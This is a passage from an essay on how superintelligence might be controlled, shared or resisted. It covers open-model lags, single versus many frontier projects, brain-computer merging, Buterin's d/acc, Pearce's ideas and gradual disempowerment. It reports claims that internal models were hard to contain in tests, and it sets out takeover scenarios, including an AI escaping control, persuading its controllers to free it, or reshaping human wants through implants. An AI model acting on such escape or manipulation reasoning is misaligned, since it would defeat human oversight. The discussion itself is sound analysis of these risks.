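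Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", abilities that are enormous by today's standards, from what Bostrom calls "superpowers", which must exceed the matching abilities of the rest of civilisation combined. Only one actor can therefore have a particular superpower at any time. A system that could hack into any computer of 2026 would have a supercapability, but it wouldn't be a superpower if everyone else had equally advanced defences.

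Drexler argues that a well-prepared world could live safely alongside superintelligent agents that did not share human values. Before such agents existed, rival teams of AI systems would design attacks and defences. Governments or others would then build security systems with far more resources than any likely attacker, and monitor who had dangerous equipment. The defenders might have no time for these preparations if a project took off in three months.

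Drexler accepts that the services could have a single owner. He writes that one group might get far ahead if progress accelerated steeply and depended on private tools. His model responds to the fear of one runaway mind but doesn't address the concern that one company could dominate.

AI has also become less specialised than in his picture, since developers now use the same large model for translation, programming and mathematics. Still, many people can use a single model at once. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI could together far outperform humanity without forming one strategic actor, because different parties might control different copies.

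### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models provide the clearest evidence of how fast abilities spread. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to calculate a lag of about 4.4 months, and cites Epoch AI's estimate of four months.

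These figures make a lasting monopoly look unlikely at the present pace. Even if progress were a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, 93 days would bring about 25 years of progress at that era's pace, a little short of Kokotajlo's standard.

Mozilla also found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would close a 4.4-month gap in about eleven months. Raschka later put the best open model about three months behind, which is consistent with a narrowing gap, though he compared scores, not task lengths. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring the gap with one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI. It judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding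 tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

Open weights have so far spread the use of AI more widely than the ability to advance it. People can run and adapt the models they download, but they can't necessarily build the next one, so they depend on a few developers for new models. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. For the Axios news report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. These include the models behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results. The sources also said that internal models had been difficult, if not impossible, to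 contain or control in tests. None of these models has yet far surpassed people in virtually every field.

The lead that matters for control is the lead over the best model anyone else has, released or not. If a company's internal model were six months ahead of its public one, and open models trailed the public one by three months, the internal model would be nine months ahead of open models. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. A rival may have an equally good secret model. The public would then be far behind, but neither company would have a decisive advantage over the other.

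### One frontier project or many

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. Mills describes one idea in which the top companies would keep the most capable models to themselves and give outsiders only products built on them, for example for science or business.

The case for restricting access this way is that a company can withdraw a product, but no one can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Regulators would also have fewer places to watch. Bostrom thought that authorities could easily monitor very large projects but would struggle to trace small ones that had been secret from the start. A secure lead also gives a company time to work on safety. A company six months ahead could spend five months testing its system and still be first, which a company one month ahead could not do.

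But keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The company would still use it, possibly to build the next model, and fewer outsiders could see what it could do. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. If one company held the only frontier model, its customers could not take their business elsewhere, and people who wanted to augment themselves with the best AI would have to accept the company's terms.

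Mozilla sees open AI as a defence against this kind of control and gives examples of what people have done without asking a large company's permission. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Mozilla also says that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

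Small, useful models like these are compatible with strict limits on the most dangerous ones. Whether to let more developers build frontier models is a harder question. More developers would mean more people able to check and oppose one another, but also more people who could make a catastrophic mistake. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause disaster, that risk probably outweighs the benefit until developers know how to align one.

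Some arrangements fall between one project and many. Drexler suggests dividing complementary abilities among organisations, so that each depends on the others and can see what they are doing. Hanson suggests that developers might own shares in one another, exchange certain information, and carry insurance against the harm their AI could do. A company that owned a large part of its rival would lose less if the rival won. But shares and insurance have value only while courts can enforce them, so these arrangements would have to prevent a decisive advantage, since they could do little once a developer had one.

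### Who would be in control

The number of people who build a superintelligence need not match the number who control it, a distinction made in Grace's guide. Thousands of engineers might build a system controlled by one executive, and a small team might build one controlled by an elected government. Control could end up with nobody, a few people or many, after either a fast take-off (months) or a slow one (decades).

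| | Nobody controls it | A few people do | Many people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | The leading company's AI escapes and takes over | The leading company keeps its AI obedient and secret | The AI answers to an international body that governments created beforehand |
| Slow | People come to rely on a web of AI systems that no one can switch off | One government or company gradually acquires most of the chips | Methods and models spread, and laws still bind their owners |

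Takahashi describes a slow loss of control to an ecosystem of AI systems that depend on one another and on human society, and that would be as hard to stop as the Internet or the power grid. In the opposite case, where take-off is fast but humans keep control, Kokotajlo suggests that a project with a decisive advantage might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. A fast take-off makes shared control harder because governments would have to agree on it before take-off began. They would have time to agree during a slow take-off, but they still might not.

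Once a superintelligence that nobody controls has taken over, augmented people cannot influence it, however clever they are. Any benefit they still get from their abilities depends on what the system leaves them. Before the takeover, they might spot a flaw in its design or persuade its makers to wait. The slow ecosystem is easier to change, because augmented engineers might understand parts of it well enough to repair them or make people less dependent on them.

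When a few people are in control, everyone else's influence depends on those few. Staff have some power today because their company needs them and they can refuse to do something they think is wrong, but they lose that power once AI can do their jobs. Augmentation might make the rulers more competent without making them kinder. The rulers could also offer it to everyone and keep their power, for example by providing implants that work only with their own AI.

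Augmentation would be most useful if many people shared control of AI systems. Citizens, owners and officials would still decide what to ask of the systems and which recommendations to accept, and they could decide better if they understood more. They could have a say without being smarter than the AI, just as a patient can refuse an operation without knowing more medicine than the surgeon.

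## Whether augmented people and superintelligence can coexist

Citizens who shared control of AI systems might lose it, because the systems would do more of the work each year and depend less on people. Several writers have proposed ways for people to keep a role alongside superintelligence, the most ambitious of which is to merge people with it.

### Merging with AI

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate and only one can. He thought the best outcome was probably for people and AI to become a single team. Elon Musk has described a similar symbiosis as the long-term aim of his implant company, Neuralink.

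The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy wants to speed up the augmentation of human intelligence. In an early 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*, he estimated that superintelligence was three to ten years away. He said people would be to it as ants are to people, and he saw no guarantee that it would respect human rights. He proposes connecting brains to computer chips so closely that people gain from every improvement in the chips, and he wants at least millions of people to have such a connection.

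Neuralink began with surgery for patients, but McConaghy described a route that starts with products that need no surgery, such as glasses that track the eyes or a headset that reads electrical signals through the scalp. People might use them to send silent text messages or share a picture they had imagined. He expected regulators and the public to become more willing to accept implants once many users wanted a faster connection. The host, Jim Rutt, could not imagine wearing a bulky device on his face to send slow messages when he could use his phone. McConaghy agreed that a product would have to be five or ten times better at something, and hoped dozens of companies would try until one succeeded.

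McConaghy also expects a fast connection to keep the machine half of a merged mind aligned with the human half. Developers already train language models by having people rate the models' answers. After a merger, each person would correct their own machine continuously, and a slow link would let it drift from what the person wanted.

Critics doubt that the human part of a human-computer hybrid would matter much. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposals, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that the electronic part would dwarf the biological part, so the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil supports connecting brains to computers, but thought it would let people keep up with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

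De Garis concludes too quickly that because the brain would contribute little, it would have little influence. A rudder is a small part of a ship but still sets its course. However, a person can steer only as fast as they can decide. Zheng and Meister put human output at about 10 bits per second, and a yes or no carries at most one bit, so a person could approve no more than about ten steps a second, even without stopping to think. If the machine part took 10,000 steps a second, the person could approve or reject at most about one in a thousand, so they would have to set general aims and trust the machine with everything else.

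Those decisions would also slow down the merged person and machine, as they do people who use AI tools, so a rival who let the machine decide everything would be faster. If the implant can write to the brain as well as read from it, the machine could also change what the person wants. The person would then sincerely approve the machine's plans, so requiring their approval would not protect anyone.

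Sotala and Yampolskiy think the effect of a brain extension on a person's values depends largely on its design. An extension that worked on the same principles as the brain and gradually became part of it might leave those values intact, while programs that work very differently from a brain might not. They cite Bostrom's worry that people would hand one skill after another to modules without consciousness, until they no longer experienced anything. People who accepted such modules could outcompete those who refused.

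Merging would therefore be more likely to let people share AI's gains than to let them direct AI. It would also probably come after superintelligence. McConaghy's dates have superintelligence arriving by 2034, while an implant that improved a healthy person's thinking would not contribute until about 2040 at the earliest. Trying to develop such implants sooner could do harm. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) points out that brain-computer interfaces, like much of the work on making AI obedient, would speed up the technology race they are meant to make safer. He could not tell whether enhancing human abilities this way would raise or lower the underlying danger.

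### Buterin's decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, would rather prevent anyone from becoming dominant. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he called his approach d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Developers would speed up technologies that protect people, especially those that work without a powerful central authority. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) quotes the essay at length and responds to it.

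Buterin's model is Switzerland, which its neighbours can easily trade with but would find hard to invade. He argues that when attack is difficult, small communities can govern themselves without giving a protector great power over them.

Buterin's experience with Ethereum gave him another reason to favour defence. He advised a scheme that let users help decide which projects received money. After some Twitter influencers became top earners, he suggested letting users pay to reduce a project's funding as well as to increase it. Many people hated the change. He concluded that groups without a central authority are much worse at dealing with harm than at rewarding good work. Good defences partly avoid this difficulty because they protect people without anyone having to agree on who the attackers are.

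Buterin doubts that creating many superintelligent AIs to check one another would keep power balanced for long. Many markets turn into monopolies, and an AI that improved itself could pull ahead quickly, leaving nobody strong enough to restore the balance. Nielsen agrees, because in information businesses one company often ends up with most of the market.

Buterin therefore prefers tools that enhance human thinking to AIs that act independently. If people give feedback at each step, developers have less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI, and the AI has fewer chances to do something nobody wanted. People would keep real agency instead of becoming the AIs' pets. He also thinks AI developers would find this approach more appealing than a demand to stop, because it gives them something profitable to build. He would like a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work on brain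 interfaces, because companies would otherwise control devices that read and write people's thoughts.

Buterin gives a strong argument against his own proposal. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, and suspects that most adults in that position could persuade the child to sign a paper freeing them. He was describing a person who gives orders to a separate superintelligence, but the analogy also applies to someone who gives feedback at each step to a much smarter planner. Buterin also expects civilisations in which people let AI take the lead to outperform those in which people insist on control.

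Nielsen answers with the example of chess, where computers play far better than people, yet there is no sign of them taking over the world championship. People keep their place there because the organisers can exclude computers. Companies and armies compete without an organiser, so people could keep their places in them only if governments agreed on similar rules and enforced them.

Nielsen is also less hopeful about open-source tools. His web browser is open source, so in principle he can change it, but in practice he uses what its makers give him. Very few people have the skill and time to do otherwise, and he expects toolmakers to gain more power over everyone else as people depend more on technology. A superintelligence might help by rewriting the browser on request. Nielsen thinks this would return only some of the lost control, because saying exactly what you want is a difficult skill,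 as film directors know. Augmentation might help with this, since people who understood their tools better could ask for better ones.

Companies also supply too little defence, because safety often benefits people who never paid for it. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin's 2023 essay did not explain how to change these incentives. According to Coinlive, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable, and creating a worldwide mechanism for a "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware. Liability would give companies a financial reason to prevent harm. The pause is harder to reconcile with decentralisation,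 because some group would have to decide when to use it.

The approach assumes that defence can keep up, as it can with fire. Nielsen writes that nobody makes matches safe, but that as of 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials and ways of detecting fires. He fears that a superintelligence will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end civilisation and that no defence could stop. If such recipes exist, spreading power widely would give more people the chance to use one.

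### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce predicts that people will drive the growth of intelligence themselves. He accepts that changing the genes of future children would take hundreds or thousands of years to have its full effect, but his prediction depends on adults editing their own genes with help from specialized AI. The software would simulate many genetic changes, and the person would adopt the best ones. Now smarter, and with better software, they would plan the next round.

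Pearce's own example shows why the software would be necessary. Scientists gave mice extra copies of the gene NR2B, and the mice learned better but seemed to feel more pain. A person who made the same change might also add a pain-reducing version of another gene, SCN9A, and would then have to find out what the two did together. A hundred edits have 4,950 possible pairs, not counting larger combinations. Pearce notes that proper trials in people would take decades, and expects impatient enthusiasts to experiment on themselves.

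Software could not replace all of those trials, because its predictions would require data about brains. An AI that could predict how thousands of genes affect a human mind also might not stay narrow for long. If take-off lasted a year or two, machines would improve many times before the first volunteer finished one round.

Pearce argues that machines would not simply win, because he thinks consciousness is fundamental to what living minds can do and digital computers lack it. He calls these computers "zombies", meaning that they process information but experience nothing. His argument holds only if digital computers cannot be conscious and unconscious computing cannot do what consciousness does.

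Nobody has settled whether computers could be conscious. Pearce argues that decades of faster chips have produced no sign of it. He also rejects the idea that experience becomes more intense as intelligence grows, because agony and panic are among the most intense and evolutionarily oldest experiences, while abstract thought is so faint that people can barely observe it in themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that a clever machine must be conscious. But it also weakens his other claim, because if people do their most abstract thinking with so little experience, a machine might do it with none.

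AI systems' proofs of famous theorems in 2026 create a further difficulty for Pearce's view. Either these systems are unconscious, and intellectual work at that level does not require consciousness, or they are conscious, and digital computers can be conscious after all. Pearce could still say that an unconscious machine would never know what pain or joy is like, and so would lack a kind of understanding that his "full-spectrum" superintelligence would have. That may well be true, but a machine could run factories and armies without that understanding.

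Consciousness might have more effect on how valuable the future is than on who controls it. If only living brains have experiences, a world populated only by machines would contain nobody to enjoy it. That is a reason to preserve conscious minds, but it does not show that they would outcompete machines.

### A superintelligence that protects augmentation

A controlled superintelligence could give people the time and safety they need to augment their intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AGI Nanny", which would monitor the world and delay more advanced AI until people understood it better. Buterin discusses a plan for a multinational consortium to build superintelligence. He also discusses a plan for an AI that would take one decisive action to make the world easier to defend, then leave people in charge. Any of these systems might also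 invent safer implants or speed up genetic research.

A superintelligence charged with stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival would have to limit the people it protected. It would need to watch augmented people who were capable of building one, or prevent people from becoming that capable. People could then augment themselves freely only up to some limit. Engineers could estimate where the danger began, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk to allow, who could exceed the limit and how people could appeal.

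Buterin found little trust in anyone who might make such decisions. In nine Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather give one group a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or delay AI by ten years for everyone. The groups included companies, governments and multinational bodies. Delay won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen sympathises but points out that Buterin's followers tend to already want alternatives to central control. The wider public might answer differently.

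The decision would also be hard to reverse. Citizens can vote out a government because officials and police will obey the next one. A superintelligence that controlled its own defences would give up power only if its designers had built it to, so the people who wrote its first instructions could have more lasting power than any elected leader. A fairer arrangement would have to let later generations change those instructions without allowing an ambitious group to seize the system.

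Watching for danger gives power to whoever does the watching. Nielsen hopes technical limits on surveillance could make it safer than if people simply had to trust the watchers, although he says nobody yet knows how to do this in general. One promising method is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without unscrambling it. A company that makes DNA could use it to check orders for dangerous sequences without reading the harmless ones. A protector might one day check an implant for forbidden functions in the same way, without learning what its owner was thinking.

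Even a kind protector might leave people with little to do. In Iain Banks's Culture novels, superintelligent Minds give people almost everything they want. Buterin objects that the Minds are completely in charge and use people as pawns. Nielsen replies that forces larger than any individual already dominate people's lives. Someone who says they must build superintelligence because China otherwise will, for example, has already given up much of their freedom to choose. The comparison has some merit, but people can still reform a company or a government, partly because neither can run without them. A citizen of the Culture could have every available augmentation and still have no influence over anything important.

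### Losing influence without a fast take-off

People could lose their influence over decades without any sudden leap by AI. The economic principle of comparative advantage seems to offer them some protection, because it means that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a person and a machine can each write reports or cook meals.

| | Reports in an hour | Meals in an hour | Reports given up to cook one meal |
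|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but it could write five reports in the time it takes to cook one meal. If its owner gives the person two reports for each meal, the person can cook two meals an hour and get four reports, instead of writing one. The owner ends up with three more reports for every meal the person cooks. Both are better off, so the person has work.

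Comparative advantage does not determine how much the work pays. The person cooks two meals in an hour, and the machine could cook them in six minutes, so the owner will never pay more for the person's hour than six minutes of machine time costs. If machine time costs $50 an hour, the limit is $5 an hour, or $40 for an eight-hour day. If machine time falls to $1 an hour, the limit is 80 cents a day, which may be too little to live on even though the person still has a comparative advantage in cooking.

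Wages could stay higher if machines remained scarce, or if customers insisted on a human cook. Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, but they would not create more land, and people would have to compete for it with whoever could use it most profitably. Augmentation would help, but perhaps not enough. An implant that let the person cook five times as fast would raise the wage limit from 80 cents a day to $4.

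The decline of working horses is a precedent for how people could lose their work to AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economic historian Gregory Clark, who found that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark writes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed employed, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that comparative advantage assumes the stronger party will trade. An AI might prefer to remove people and replace them with better trading partners if it could.

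A job doesn't guarantee political influence either. If the cook in the example went on strike for an hour, the owner would lose only six minutes of machine time.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this reasoning to whole societies. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and people's loss of influence in one area can lead to losses in others. For example, a government that raised most of its money from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies could use their wealth to lobby for rules that suited them. This can happen without anyone planning a takeover, because each firm and ministry can sensibly choose to use AI where it works better. People may later be unable to reverse the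 result.

Buterin gives the example of a dictator with a robot army. Dictators have always needed soldiers who were willing to fight, and soldiers can refuse. With robots, a dictator could invade a neighbour within hours of losing his temper.

People who tried to keep up with superintelligence might become something they would not now want to be. Sotala and Yampolskiy review arguments that competition would favour new kinds of minds. Most of these arguments are about uploads, which are software copies of human brains. Hanson expects employers to copy the uploads who work best and agree to be copied. Over time, most uploads might not mind being deleted as long as another copy survived. Bostrom fears that humour, love and parenthood would fade because they no longer helped anyone to compete.

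These pressures would be weaker among people with biological bodies, who cannot copy themselves overnight. But people can adopt a device much faster than a population can evolve. Suppose 1% of people accept an implant that makes them care only about work, and their wealth then grows 10% a year faster than everyone else's. If they began with 1% of all wealth, they would have about 15% after 30 years and 54% after 50. No one would have forced the others to change, but they would have less and less say in how the economy worked.

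None of this is inevitable. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves suspect that the pressures on uploads may be milder than they look. Hanson thinks AIs could respect human property, much as younger people respect retirees' savings even though they could take them. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested taxing machines to support people. Voters could still pass such laws in the early years, which is the best reason to doubt that gradual change must leave people powerless.

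The comparison with pensioners is flawed, since workers protect the old partly because they expect to be old themselves, and AIs don't expect to become human. A clever AI could also respect property rights and still persuade people to make a series of bad trades that left them with almost nothing. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that laws alone would not be enough, because once AIs became powerful, enforcing the laws would require other AIs that reliably shared human values. Augmented people could help most before AIs become that powerful, while their votes and work still count.

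### Understanding for its own sake

People often tell Andy Matuschak, who designs software for learning, and Michael Nielsen that they should work on AGI or brain implants instead of tools for thought. In a 2019 essay, they explain that AGI and brain implants have fairly definite goals, whereas they want to do open-ended exploration of how tools could expand the range of thoughts people can have. They argue that language and writing came from this kind of exploration. Nobody could have set out to invent language, because nobody yet knew what it was.

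Matuschak and Nielsen also think tools for thought receive too little money. A company can spend years developing a new way to draw or reason on a screen, and competitors can then copy it cheaply. The design program Sketch copied Adobe's Illustrator in this way, and Figma later took users from both. Society gains from the copying, but the inventor loses much of the reward. AGI and implants already attracted far more money, so they were nearly certain that an extra person would do more good working on tools for thought.

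They went further and thought it plausible that tools for thought would be more important than AGI over the next few decades. AI's progress since 2019 makes that hard to believe, but their argument about neglected work doesn't depend on it. They also expected the fields to merge eventually, for example in an implant that might let someone imagine five dimensions or follow several trains of thought at once.

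This kind of change still has value when a machine is faster. In the late 1940s, the physicists Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman presented two ways of calculating how light and matter interact. Schwinger used familiar algebra and won immediate praise, while Feynman's strange diagrams baffled the audience. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* recounts that the methods were mathematically equivalent, but physicists gradually found that the diagrams gave them a more powerful way to think, which they would not have gained from a machine that delivered only the final number.

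Carter and Nielsen value the growth of human intelligence for its own sake. If this view is right, augmented people would still have something worth gaining, provided they survive with enough food, time and freedom to use their minds. They might still be unable to compete with a superintelligence or influence what it did.
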